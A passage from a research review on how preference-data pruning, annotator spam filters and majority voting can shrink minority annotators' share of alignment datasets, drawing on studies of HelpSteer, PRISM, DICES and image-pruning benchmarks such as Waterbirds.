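Real datasets mix disputed prompts with undisputed ones. Suppose the two groups disagree as above on 10 per cent of prompts, and everybody favours A by 1 on the remaining 90 per cent. If a team drops only the pairs with negative margins, the minority's retention ratio is still 0.42 on the disputed prompts but 0.95 overall, so the loss is easy to miss in the overall figure.

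The loss is harder to detect when the subset is smaller. The scoring model's margin for a choice of A is 1 on the undisputed prompts and 0.57 on the disputed ones. Undisputed pairs with a margin of 1 make up about 66 per cent of the dataset, so they fill a 10 per cent subset on their own. The minority's expected retention ratio rises to 1, even though the subset contains nothing about the subject on which the groups differ. The trained model's behaviour on that subject would depend on its earlier training and on what it learned from unrelated prompts.

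A rule that ignores labels and selects pairs with small score gaps can instead keep both sides' choices, because it would select disputed prompts first. The Alignment Data Map selects pairs this way, but it also requires the answers to score well on average. If the scoring model rates every answer on a minority subject poorly, the whole prompt would still be removed.

### When the prompt reveals the group

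The derivation assumes that the scoring model's input contains nothing that separates the two groups. In practice, the prompt often hints at the group by mentioning a religion, a place or a local custom. Suppose the prompt identifies the group perfectly and the scoring model has learned what each group prefers. The minority's choices of B then have a margin of +1, just like the majority's choices of A. Dropping negative margins now removes only the choices people made against their own leaning, as the filter's designers intended. This keeps 73.1 per cent of each group's pairs, so the minority's share stays at 20 per cent, and all of its surviving pairs favour B.

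This happens only if the scoring model was trained on enough of the group's pairs. BeeS trains its small model on 2,000 random pairs, about 20 of which would come from a group that supplied 1 per cent of the data. Selective DPO trains its scoring models on half the dataset, which is far more, but that half may still contain only a handful of examples on a rare subject.

Suppose the model has half-learned the minority's preference, so that choices of B on the minority's prompts have a margin of +0.5. A filter that removes negative margins would keep these pairs. But the majority's choices of A have margins of +1 and make up 58 per cent of the dataset, so a 10 per cent subset chosen by highest margin would contain no minority pairs. Real margins are spread out, so some minority pairs would probably survive, but the ranking would still favour the majority's pairs, even though the model scores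 the minority's choice higher in every minority pair. A rule that kept the pairs with margins closest to zero, positive or negative, would select the minority's pairs first.

So the same group's share of the subset can grow or shrink depending on whether the scoring model predicts its preferences wrongly, has partly learned them or has learned them well. Knowing the name of the selection method is not enough to tell which case applies.

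### Whose labels and whose taste

Most of the successes described above come from UltraFeedback, which has GPT-4 labels, and AlpacaEval uses GPT-4 models both to judge answers and to write the ones they are compared against. An improvement in this setup shows that a subset trains a model more efficiently to give answers that GPT-4 rates highly, but it doesn't show that a filter can separate human error from human disagreement.

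Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Single* that in nearly 30 per cent of UltraFeedback samples, at least one of GPT-4's grades for separate criteria, such as honesty or helpfulness, conflicted with the overall preference. Their selection method keeps the pairs on which these grades agree most. The conflicts are between criteria rather than people, but the method again improves results by removing cases that require a trade-off.

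The results on human labels are more mixed. Deng and colleagues tested BeeS on TL;DR, a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts with human ratings. A model trained on 2,000 selected pairs had a win rate of 83 per cent, compared with 37 per cent for one trained on the full dataset of about 93,000. On HH, the win rates were 90.25 per cent for the selected subset and 92 per cent for the full dataset, a difference of seven answers out of 400. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, a model trained on a subset of HH scored 70.5 per cent on RewardBench, compared with 71.1 for the full dataset. In the Alignment Data Map experiments with human-labelled pairs, every DPO-trained model won between 4.3 and 5.0 per cent of AlpacaEval comparisons, whichever subset it was trained on.

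Selection can therefore work on human labels, at least for summaries. But GPT-4 also judged the results for TL;DR and HH, and RewardBench has one correct answer per question. None of these tests would show that a minority's preferences had been lost, and on some of them, scores could rise as a result of the loss.

In the 80–20 example, a model with β = 1 and no initial leaning, trained to an exact fit on all the pairs, would give A 64 per cent of the time. If it were trained only on the pairs left after dropping those with negative margins, it would always give A. A judge with the majority's taste would record a large improvement. So would a poll of all the annotators, because the share who receive the answer they lean toward rises from 58 to 80 per cent. Among the minority, that share falls from 36 per cent to zero. One would expect a higher average score whether the filter had removed noise,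 a minority's view, or both.

### No counts by annotator group

None of the studies of these selection methods reports how many pairs were kept from each group of annotators, and a search found no retention ratios by age, religion, nationality or any other annotator characteristic. The claim that margin-based selection reduces minorities' share of the data therefore rests on derivations like the one above, with some indirect support.

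The closest evidence comes from a method with the opposite purpose. To train a reward model for a particular minority, *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) keeps only the minority's pairs that a general reward model gets wrong. This left about a half or a third of the pairs. A filter that used the same general reward model and dropped pairs with negative margins would discard roughly the pairs that this method keeps.

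It is unclear whether that loss is unusually heavy, because there is no matching figure for the majority. The UltraFeedback reward model of Cui and colleagues disagreed with about a third of human choices. By that standard, losing a third of a group's pairs would be ordinary, while losing half would mean that the reward model predicted the group's choices no better than chance. The comparison is loose because the reward models and datasets differ and the cultural method's adjustable threshold affects how much it keeps.

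*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) compares the labels in open DPO datasets with the scores of a separate reward model, and reports the results by task category rather than by annotator. It finds that in most categories, a non-negligible share of pairs have negative margins, meaning the reward model scores the rejected response above the chosen one. The paper treats this as a reason to filter by reward. A similar table by annotator group would show directly whose preferences this filtering removes, and PRISM has the annotator information needed to make one.

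Outsiders also know little about which commercial models depend on such filters. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of developers' published documents, found no information on whether Google filtered the human preference data for Gemini or how much it had collected.

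## Is a dissenting annotator wrong, or in a minority?

Selection methods usually start from a finished dataset. By then, its developers may already have dismissed some annotators, deleted outlying labels and merged the remaining labels into a single verdict. These filters check annotators against one another or against the developers, so they can filter out minority views. Whether deleting a dissenting label corrects a mistake or discards a real preference depends partly on what the developers wanted annotators for.

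### Three accounts of what annotators are for

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for annotators. Under extension, annotators apply the developers' judgement to more cases than the developers have time for. Under evidence, they supply information about something independent of the developers. This may be a fact, such as whether a medication dose is right, or a community's views, such as whether people find a word offensive. Under authority, a representative group of annotators has some right to decide how the system behaves.

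| Role | What a dissenting label is | Does agreement between annotators indicate quality? |
|---|---|---|
| Extension of the developers | A mistake, if the developers would have chosen differently | Yes |
| Evidence about a fact | Probably a mistake, unless the dissenter knows more than the others | Yes |
| Evidence about a community's views | Part of the finding | No |
| Authority | A vote | No |

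OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early model trained on human preferences, is Coyne's main example of extension. Its developers wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences", and they tended to reject annotators who agreed with them less than 75 per cent of the time. Coyne classes Anthropic's HH dataset as evidence instead, because the crowdworkers decided for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant and Anthropic did not filter them by agreement. Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed 63 per cent of the time, so a typical HH annotator might well have failed OpenAI's test, although the tasks differed.

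In Coyne's framework, whether developers can justifiably discard a dissenting label depends on the role they have given annotators. If they openly want annotators to reproduce the developers' own judgments, they have no reason to keep a label they disagree with. Annotators have authority only as members of a random or representative group whose decisions the developers have agreed to respect. Coyne objects to mixing these roles, for example by claiming to represent the public and then removing annotators for disagreeing. Coyne recommends choosing the annotators' role separately for each quality, so a company might set its chatbot's tone itself but leave politically controversial questions to a representative panel.

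Vague instructions can also produce disagreement. InstructGPT's annotators had to check that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but the instructions did not specify by whose standard. Two careful annotators might disagree because one guessed at company policy and the other gave a personal view.

### What annotators disagree about

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) estimate that pure annotation error explains fewer than a quarter of disagreements. They studied the MultiPref dataset, which has about 10,000 pairs of answers with four annotators each, and the unfiltered version of NVIDIA's HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs with three to five annotators each. They counted a pair as contested if annotators chose different answers and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By that definition, 39 per cent of pairs in MultiPref and 24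 per cent in HelpSteer2 were contested.

The researchers built a list of causes of disagreement from 100 contested pairs per dataset. Three of them then classified 50 more pairs from each dataset to check that they applied the list consistently. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100 per cent.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Task open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
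| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Two different kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

In one prompt, the user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. The two answers were 356 and 53 words long, and people reasonably differed over which they wanted. In another prompt, the user told the model to pretend to be a database server. One answer described what such a server does, and the other started acting like one.

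The last row of the table covers mistakes in the models' answers that some annotators missed or minded less than others did. The table has no category for a misclick or a hurried judgement, and a careless label on two answers of different lengths could easily end up under "length". So the study shows that most contested pairs contain something sensible to disagree about, but not that each dissenting label was sincere. Much of the disagreement also concerns length and layout, and a minority that likes short answers need not be a religious or ethnic one, so whether dissent follows demographic lines is a separate question.

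Zhang and colleagues then tested whether reward models can be used to identify contested pairs. A reward model should ideally give the two answers similar scores when people disagree. They measured the chance that a contested pair would have a smaller score gap than an uncontested one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Standard Bradley-Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49. Training them on every individual label instead of the majority's choice made little difference.

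This result complicates the 80–20 example used for the selection rules, in which a perfectly fitted scoring model gave disputed prompts a smaller margin than undisputed ones. If real reward models don't do this, a rule that keeps prompts with small margins may miss the disputed ones. A rule that keeps prompts with large margins may include them, but with only the majority's labels.

Reward models that predict both the average opinion and the range of opinions did better, scoring between 0.55 and 0.65. On MultiPref, one of them was also as accurate as the standard model at predicting which answer people chose. Language models used as judges had the same weakness as standard reward models. On MultiPref, a judge picked a winner about as often in contested pairs (73.8 per cent) as in pairs on which annotators agreed (73.1 per cent).

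### Majority votes and outlying labels

When several people label the same pair, developers commonly train on the majority's choice. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 346 papers on annotation and identified majority voting as one of the main points where minority views disappear.

If 20 per cent of annotators always prefer answer B and the rest always prefer A, then 20 per cent of labels will favour B when one randomly chosen annotator labels each pair. That share falls to 10.4 per cent with a majority vote among three annotators, and to 5.8 per cent with five. A team that pays for more annotators but keeps only the winning answer therefore makes the minority less visible.

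*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) uses a related rule. About 1,000 annotators in the US scored answers for helpfulness from 0 to 4. Three people scored each answer, and two more joined if the first three differed by more than two points. The team kept the three scores closest to one another, then dropped any prompt for which even those differed by more than two points. In a presentation of the dataset, Wang and colleagues give the example of an answer scored 0, 0, 0, 0 and 4, whose average falls from 0.8 to 0 after the filter.

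If 20 per cent of annotators give a 4 wherever the other 80 per cent give a 0, this rule always ends in perfect agreement, because any five scores include at least three that are identical. The final check for disagreement therefore removes nothing. The minority's share of the surviving scores falls from 20 to 5.8 per cent, a retention ratio of 0.29. Real scores are more graded, so the actual loss is probably smaller.

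In HelpSteer2, Cohen's kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 and then to 0.791, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Clearer guidelines produced some of the first increase. But deleting the scores that disagree raises kappa whether or not those scores were mistaken. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that differences can reflect individual preferences, and chose the two-point limit as a compromise between keeping data and reducing noise.

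About half of all the annotations never reached the final dataset, and the rules above explain only part of that loss. Answers had an average of 3.41 annotators, so keeping three scores for 90 per cent of them would discard only about a fifth of the scores. Much of the remaining loss presumably came from quality checks by the company that supplied the annotators. It removed the work of people whom it considered untrustworthy or whose agreement with others was consistently low. Sincere annotators with unusual preferences could have been removed for low agreement.

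NVIDIA's later datasets ask annotators to compare two answers directly. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), annotators also wrote their reasons, and only 5.9 per cent of these mentioned stylistic factors, which were counted separately from length. The paper attributes this to its guidance to focus on substance. This is an example of extension, since the guidelines discourage some preferences before anyone has expressed them.

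*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) again keeps the three labels that agree most and drops a pair if those three still differ by more than two points. The stated reason is that such a task was "overly subjective" or that annotators had overlooked something. These are very different problems, but the pair is dropped in either case. A pair can stay in as a tie if some annotators slightly prefer A and others slightly prefer B, so the rule filters out strong disagreement but not mild disagreement.

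NVIDIA publishes up to three individual preferences for each of HelpSteer3's 40,476 samples, but with outliers already removed. HelpSteer2 is more informative here. Xu and colleagues note that it was first released with only average scores and that an update added the individual annotations.

### Who gets removed as a spammer

Crowdsourcing sites pay by the task, so some people click through without reading. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested whether common filters can tell these spammers from people who sincerely disagree. They needed datasets in which other checks had already identified the spammers but their answers had been kept. Of the 22 datasets they considered, only two qualified, and neither contains preference pairs. One was DICES-350, in which 123 annotators, 19 of them spammers, judged 350 items for harmful language. The other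 was a survey in which 207 Mechanical Turk workers, 40 of them spammers, answered 16 questions about their experience of the work.

Fleisig and colleagues compared three methods of filtering out annotators with removing them at random. The simplest scores each annotator by their average kappa with every other annotator. CrowdTruth also rewards agreement, but it penalises disagreement less on items that divide everyone. MACE assumes that each item has one true answer, and that an annotator either gives it or follows a personal spamming habit, such as always clicking the same option. It then estimates how often each annotator spams.

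Each filter ranks annotators by reliability, and the researchers removed a growing number from the bottom. On the survey, no filter classified people more accurately at any threshold than leaving everyone in. Removing a spammer adds one correct classification and removing a sincere person takes one away, so at every threshold at least half of the people removed were sincere. On DICES, kappa and MACE did better than leaving everyone in only while they removed fewer than 10 per cent of annotators, and CrowdTruth soon did worse.

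The filters also generally made the remaining answers less varied, CrowdTruth most of all. Once they had removed more than about 5 per cent of annotators, the average answer moved away from that of the sincere annotators. Fleisig and colleagues therefore recommend removing less than 5 per cent. But spammers made up 15 per cent of one dataset and 19 per cent of the other, so staying under that limit leaves most of them in.

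The filters do badly because they are built on the assumption that spammers answer erratically. Most of the real spammers gave answers about as varied as everyone else's, and the ones who stood out were unusually repetitive. Repetitive spammers have an advantage under any filter based on agreement. Suppose 80 per cent of people call an item safe and 20 per cent call it unsafe. The filter will remove a sincere member of the minority before a spammer who always clicks "safe", because the spammer agrees with more of the other annotators.

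Simulations supported this explanation. All three filters were good at catching artificial spammers who answered at random. When the spammers always gave the dataset's most common answer, kappa and CrowdTruth failed on both datasets. MACE caught every one of them on DICES but failed on the survey, where most questions had the same most common answer, so spammers who repeated it appeared competent.

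Something similar could happen with preference pairs, although nobody appears to have tested it. Annotators tend to favour longer answers, so a lazy annotator who always picks the longer one would look reliable, while someone who sincerely prefers short answers would look suspect. The study also counts dissenters without dividing them by background, so it gives no retention ratio for any demographic group.

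### Why careless labels matter most for small groups

Some labels are wrong. An annotator who preferred the answer naming Jacob Zuma as South Africa's president in late 2023 would have made a factual mistake rather than expressed a minority view.

Other dissenting ratings may not reflect any opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for annotators who contradicted themselves. One PRISM participant rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. PRISM participants rated two nearly identical exchanges in 683 cases, and their ratings differed by at least 15 points in 136 of them (20 per cent). The researchers examined 44 of these 136 in which the exchanges were exactly the same, and judged that the participant had no real preference in 25 and had formed one on the spot in 14. These figures come from replies rated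 one at a time, and people may be more consistent when they compare two side by side.

In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings from 0 to 100, one annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version of it. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts, because inconsistent annotators tended to rate prompts as less harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing these annotators would produce a better reward model.

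Careless labels can distort the recorded preferences of small groups the most. Suppose 15 per cent of annotators are careless, as in DICES. Among all 1,394 annotators in PRISM, the careless share would almost always be between 13 and 17 per cent, but a group of 14 would have about a 15 per cent chance of including four or more careless members. If the sincere members prefer B by 80 to 20 and four careless members choose at random, the group's recorded preference shrinks to about 71 to 29. After a random cut to 10 per cent of pairs, only a split of about 73 to 27 or wider can be reliably detected in the group's data, so four careless members would be enough to hide its preference.

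Filtered data can also train good reward models. A 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model scored 88.8 per cent on RewardBench after training on HelpSteer2, compared with 66.1 per cent after training on the original HelpSteer, which had one annotator per answer. The prompts and answers also changed, so filtering accounts for only part of the improvement.

Repeating a question is a fairer test than measuring agreement with other annotators, because it compares each person's answers with their own, so a consistent dissenter passes. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic and ideological traits explained little or none of the inconsistency, so removing inconsistent annotators should not affect any one group much more than others. But spammers who always click the same option are also consistent. To catch them, a team needs other signals Fleisig and colleagues recommend, such as the time spent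 on each task and test questions with known answers.

### Comparing dissenters with their own group

A team that knows which group each annotator belongs to can check whether a dissenter disagrees with everyone or only with people outside the group. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) builds this check into a statistical model. Like MACE, the model assumes that each label is either the annotator's true answer or spam that follows the annotator's habits, but it allows each group its own true answer to each item. It then estimates the group answers and individual reliabilities that best explain the recorded labels. If several members of a group who are reliable elsewhere all choose B while everyone else chooses A, the group most likely prefers B. If only one member chooses B, and that person often departs from the group, the label is most likely spam.

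Ivey and colleagues first tested this on simulated data, where they knew the right answers. With a 20 per cent minority, NUTMEG's estimates of each annotator's reliability correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE.

They then varied the minority's size from 10 to 50 per cent of 150 annotators, and the number of annotators per item from 3 to 15. The two groups disagreed on a fifth of items, and 10 per cent of labels were spam. For a minority of 30 per cent, five annotators per item were enough to recover its true answers with 92 per cent accuracy. For a minority of 10 per cent, even 15 were too few to reach that accuracy. Copying the majority's true answers would have been right 80 per cent of the time, since the groups agreed on four fifths of items.

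Probability explains most of the difference. If five annotators are chosen at random for each item, a group that makes up 30 per cent of the pool will have no member on about 17 per cent of items, and a group that makes up 10 per cent will have none on 59 per cent. Even with 15 annotators per item, the smaller group is still missing from 21 per cent. Deliberately assigning members of the group to each item would improve its representation far more than adding annotators at random.

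The simulated data follow NUTMEG's own assumptions, so the test favours NUTMEG. On real ratings, classifiers trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted each group's judgements of politeness better than classifiers trained on majority votes or on the raw labels, but there was no significant difference for offensiveness. NUTMEG also treats any departure from a group's answer as spam, so it can discount a minority within a group just as MACE can discount the group itself.

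Before testing on real ratings, Ivey and colleagues removed every group that supplied 5 per cent of the annotations or less, so the test did not cover the smallest groups. This practice is common. Munir and colleagues cite an analysis in which 42 per cent of experiments excluded minorities by dropping small categories before analysing the data.

Few preference datasets could support NUTMEG. Xu and colleagues note that the major public ones either have a single annotator per example or merge the labels into one. PRISM records its annotators' backgrounds, but only one person rated each conversation, so it has almost no overlapping labels to compare.

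## What happened to small groups when other datasets were pruned?

Nobody appears to have counted how many of each annotator group's preference pairs data selection removes. The effect of pruning on groups is better documented for classifiers, which sort images or texts into categories, because researchers often know which group each training example belongs to. They can prune a dataset, train a classifier on the remainder and measure its worst-group accuracy, which is its accuracy on the group where it does worst.

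Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, pruned eight image datasets and two text datasets. They ranked the examples by five difficulty scores and compared five ways of choosing which to keep: the hardest, the easiest, the middle, a spread across 50 levels of difficulty, or a random selection.

### Waterbirds on land

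Waterbirds, one of the image datasets, has about 4,800 training images, each showing a bird on a land or water background. The classifier has to tell landbirds from waterbirds. About 95 per cent of each type appear on the matching background, so a classifier can get most images right from the background alone.

Dharmasiri and colleagues measure this link with a ratio:

B = P(background, given the kind of bird) / P

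Water is the background in 95 per cent of the waterbird images and about 26 per cent of all the images, which gives a ratio of 3.67. The researchers call this ratio, the highest in the dataset, its bias level. An image is bias-conflicting if its ratio is below 1, as it is for landbirds on water and waterbirds on land. The training set has only 56 images of waterbirds on land, or 1.17 per cent.

When a classifier's training data was cut from a random 60 per cent of Waterbirds to a random 10 per cent, its average accuracy fell only from 97.3 to 95.3 per cent, but its worst-group accuracy fell from 67.3 to 40.5 per cent.

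The small groups kept their share of the data. The random subsets were balanced between the two kinds of bird as far as possible, and about 5 per cent of the images were bias-conflicting at either size, the same as in the full dataset. The small groups' combined retention ratio was therefore about 1, but their number of images fell from roughly 144 to 24. Every classifier had the same number of training steps, so the smaller subset did not get less training. Average accuracy barely moved because it weights each group by its share of the original data, so a classifier that got every bias-conflicting image wrong could still average 95 per cent.

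A random cut does less harm when even the smallest group is large. CivilComments is a dataset of online comments labelled toxic or neutral, in which toxic comments more often mention an identity such as female, black or Muslim. Its smallest group has 12,731 comments. Worst-group accuracy was 72.4 per cent with a random 60 per cent of the data and 77.9 per cent with a random 10 per cent. It fell to 66.6 per cent only with a random 5 per cent.

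### Why some scores pick out small groups

Three of the five scores come from a model trained on the dataset. EL2N measures how far the model's predicted probabilities are from the correct label after brief training. The uncertainty score is higher when the model spreads its probability over several labels. The forgetting score counts how often the model learns an example and then gets it wrong again. On Waterbirds, such a model can quickly learn to predict "waterbird" when the background is water. That rule fails on the bias-conflicting images, so they tend to get high scores.

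The other two scores use embeddings, lists of numbers with which a previously trained model represents each image or text. One score is an example's distance to the nearest cluster of similar examples, and the other is its distance to the centre of its class. That model has not learned which background goes with which bird in this dataset, so an odd pose can make an image look as unusual as an odd background does.

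To compare the scores, Dharmasiri and colleagues sorted each dataset by each score and measured how concentrated the bias-conflicting examples were at the top. Their measure, average precision, is 100 per cent for a perfect ordering and roughly the group's share of the data for a random one. Sorting by forgetting score gave 23.9 per cent on Waterbirds, compared with 4.7 per cent for a random order. It gave 13.8 per cent, compared with 5.0, on UrbanCars-C, where city and country cars usually appear beside matching objects. Sorting by distance to the class centre gave only 5.2 per cent on UrbanCars-C and did slightly worse than a random order on CivilComments.

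A score that finds small groups can protect or remove them, depending on which end of the ranking a team keeps. A random 10 per cent of UrbanCars-C had a bias level of 1.92, compared with 1.54 for the hardest 10 per cent by EL2N and 2.0 for the easiest. With two classes of equal size, the level can reach 2 only if at least one of the unusual combinations has disappeared, so the easiest subset had lost practically all of one small group. Subsets chosen by distance to the nearest cluster had levels of 1.92 or 1.93 under every policy.

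### Less biased subsets, but not always fairer models

The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, with average accuracy in brackets. The researchers used EL2N to select the hardest and easiest subsets. For the last column, they used the group labels to draw equal numbers at random from each group, as far as the data allowed.

| Share of data kept | Random | Hardest | Easiest | Random, groups balanced |
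|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 67.3 (97.3) | 73.2 (97.9) | 26.5 (94.9) | 77.6 (98.0) |
| 40% | 58.2 (96.6) | 74.6 (98.0) | 30.2 (95.2) | 83.3 (97.7) |
| 10% | 40.5 (95.3) | 68.5 (96.7) | 29.1 (95.1) | 88.6 (95.6) |
| 5% | 44.7 (95.3) | 31.9 (85.2) | 24.8 (94.8) | 89.0 (92.2) |

On Waterbirds and other datasets, models trained on the easiest examples kept high average accuracy but did very badly on the worst group. With 40 per cent of the data, the easiest examples gave lower worst-group accuracy than a random subset on nine of the ten datasets. The exception was CelebA, where the classifier has to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities.

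Keeping the hardest examples is a less dependable remedy. At 40 per cent, it beat a random subset on six datasets, tied on one and did worse on three. Those three included both text datasets, which matters here because preference pairs are also text.

Training on very small subsets of the hardest examples often failed altogether, even though these subsets had the lowest bias levels. A classifier trained on the hardest 10 per cent of CivilComments labelled only 10 per cent of comments correctly, whereas random guessing would get about half right. Presumably most of those hardest comments either break the usual pattern or have the wrong label, so the classifier learned the pattern backwards.

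Dharmasiri and colleagues separated the effect of balance from that of difficulty by building subsets with equal numbers of examples from each group and varying only which examples they took. Taking the hardest examples from every group gave no better worst-group accuracy than taking random or easy ones, and often gave worse. Mislabelled and very atypical examples also get high difficulty scores, and they can fill up a small subset. Leaving out the hardest 3 per cent made some of the smallest subsets slightly more biased but improved worst-group accuracy where it had collapsed.

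### When the common examples disappear

Earlier work had found that keeping the hardest examples can remove too much of the majority. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Coverage-centric Coreset Selection for High Pruning Rates*, studied CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small images in ten equal classes. When they used the forgetting score to remove 30 per cent of the images, accuracy was 95.4 per cent. When they removed 90 per cent, accuracy fell to 34 per cent with the forgetting score and 28 per cent with a score based on the classifier's margins. Keeping a random tenth of the images gave an accuracy of 79 per cent.

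Zheng and colleagues attribute the collapse to poor coverage. Easy images tend to be common ones that resemble many others, and a deep cut that keeps only the hardest images can discard all of them. They measured the average distance from each test image to the nearest image in the subset. After a 30 per cent cut, this distance was nearly the same for random selection (0.496) and the forgetting score (0.492), but after a 90 per cent cut it was larger for the forgetting score (0.631) than for random selection (0.589). To improve coverage, they drop some of the hardest images, divide the rest into bands of difficulty and draw equally from each band as far as possible. This raised accuracy after a 90 per cent cut to 85.7 per cent.

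Keeping only the hardest examples can still work much worse than random selection. In *Are Coreset Selection Methods Worth Their Cost?*, Liu and Han (2026) trained on the hardest 5 per cent of CIFAR-10, as measured by EL2N, and got 15 per cent accuracy, while the worst of 30 random subsets gave 55.5 per cent. They computed those scores very early in training, but EL2N was still at least 26 percentage points behind random selection when they used later scores. When they also counted the time each method spends scoring the data, some form of random sampling or a shorter run on the full dataset did best at all 16 budgets they tried on two datasets.

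Mild cuts can be nearly harmless. Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, removed 20 per cent of ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million images in 1,000 classes, using three different scores to choose which images to remove. Accuracy in each class stayed close to its level with the full dataset, apart from a very small drop in the classes that were already the hardest.

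That result comes from favourable conditions, since ImageNet's classes are all of similar size. Sorscher and colleagues also found that pruning by any of the scores they tested made the classes less equal in size, whether they discarded easy or hard images. Some classes consist almost entirely of low-scoring images and others of high-scoring ones, so cutting from either end removes images mainly from certain classes. For their ImageNet experiments they therefore guaranteed each class at least half the images that an even cut would leave it, which amounts to a minimum retention ratio of about 0.5.

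### Giving difficult classes a larger quota

Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe (2024), in *DRoP*, showed that pruning can remove unprotected classes entirely. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, a popular score called dynamic uncertainty arguably gave the best average accuracy of any method they tested, but it left some classes with no examples when they kept 10 per cent of the data.

Their own method, DRoP, first trains a model on the full dataset and measures its accuracy in each class on separate validation data. It then sets the fraction of each class to keep:

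fraction kept = d × (1 − r) / Z

Here d is the fraction of the whole dataset to keep, r is the model's accuracy in that class, and Z is the average error rate, weighted by class size. Suppose a team wants to keep half of a dataset with two equal classes, on which the model is 90 and 60 per cent accurate. The error rates are 0.1 and 0.4, so Z is 0.25, and the team keeps 20 per cent of the first class and 80 per cent of the second. If the formula gives more than 100 per cent for a class, DRoP keeps the whole class and spreads the excess across the others. It chooses the examples within each class at random.

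Vysogorets and colleagues explain the idea with two equally common classes of points on a line, one twice as spread out as the other. The dividing point with the lowest average error misclassifies 4.8 per cent of the narrow class and 12.1 per cent of the wide one. If the training data contain twice as many points from the wide class as from the narrow one, the dividing point moves and both classes have an error rate of 9.1 per cent. Equalising the error rates therefore raises the average error from about 8.5 to 9.1 per cent.

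On CIFAR-100, random pruning with these quotas raised worst-class accuracy from 35.8 per cent with the full dataset to 45.4 per cent with half of it, while average accuracy fell by less than 6 points. DRoP also improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

*RCAP* (Hassan, Khare and Paik, 2026) later found the benefit less consistent. It tested DRoP, under its earlier name MetriQ, alongside its own method. On iNaturalist, whose 13 groups range from 381 to 196,613 images, DRoP kept worst-group accuracy at 65 per cent after a 90 per cent cut, compared with 70 per cent for the full data. When the model was instead trained on a new random tenth of the images in each pass, worst-group accuracy fell to between 1 and 3 per cent, although average accuracy across the groups stayed at about 70 per cent. But on CIFAR-100, the same cut with DRoP lowered accuracy on the worst class from 55 to 11 per cent,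 and on ImageNet it left the worst class at zero. With 100 or 1,000 classes, a quota may leave some classes too few images to learn from.

### From birds to preference pairs

The link between difficulty and rarity should carry over to preference data, because EL2N scores and preference margins are closely related. If a model gives the recorded choice between two answers a probability of p, the pair's EL2N score is √2 × (1 − p), and under the Bradley-Terry formula p rises with the margin. Ranking pairs from easiest to hardest by EL2N is therefore the same as ranking them from largest margin to smallest, as long as the same model does the scoring. BeeS and Selective DPO keep pairs with large margins, which corresponds to keeping the easiest examples, the policy that left the worst group on Waterbirds at 25 to 30 per cent. Keeping the smallest margins corresponds to keeping the hardest examples,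 which risks losing the common ones.

The method in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* uses the same link to find a minority's distinctive preferences, but it starts with data already known to come from that minority. A high difficulty score alone would not identify the group.

The main difference is that a classifier has a correct label to learn, while a preference may not have one. A waterbird on land is still a waterbird, so one classifier can be right about all four groups, and balanced subsets brought even the worst group close to 90 per cent accuracy. If two groups of annotators want opposite answers to the same prompt, a model that can't tell who is asking can't satisfy both. Whatever subset it is trained on, its worst-group accuracy can't exceed 50 per cent, which it reaches by giving each answer half the time. Preferences may also be unstable. Ghafouri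 and colleagues found that some PRISM annotators rated an identical answer very differently on different occasions.

Some of the labels that a reward model rejects are simply mistakes. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, people agreed with 92 per cent of the reversals made by the paper's full filter, far more than with those made by either baseline model. This is evidence that a good filter can correct errors, but people with the majority's taste would also approve of reversing a minority's sincere choice. Their agreement therefore can't prove a preference label wrong in the way that a bird's species can prove a photograph's label wrong.

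An alignment dataset is most like Waterbirds when its prompts reveal the annotator's group. As long as pruning keeps enough of the small group's examples, the model can then learn a different answer for each group, just as a classifier can learn to recognise a waterbird on either background.

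## Do annotators' demographics predict their preferences?

Guaranteeing each demographic group a share of the subset preserves the group's views only if its members tend to agree with one another and to differ from everyone else. Researchers have found many average differences between groups, but a person's age, gender, race and education usually help very little in predicting how that person will judge a text. The person's earlier judgements help much more. Most of this evidence comes from ratings of safety, offensiveness and similar qualities, because few preference datasets record their annotators' demographics.

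### Group differences in safety ratings

In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. Annotators judged whether the chatbot's last answer was harmful, biased, misleading, politically partisan or against policy. DICES-350, the part of the dataset on which Fleisig and colleagues tested spam filters, has 104 US annotators, excluding 19 spammers, with 13 to 25 in each of five racial groups. They all judged the same conversations, so differences between groups cannot come from the groups seeing different conversations.

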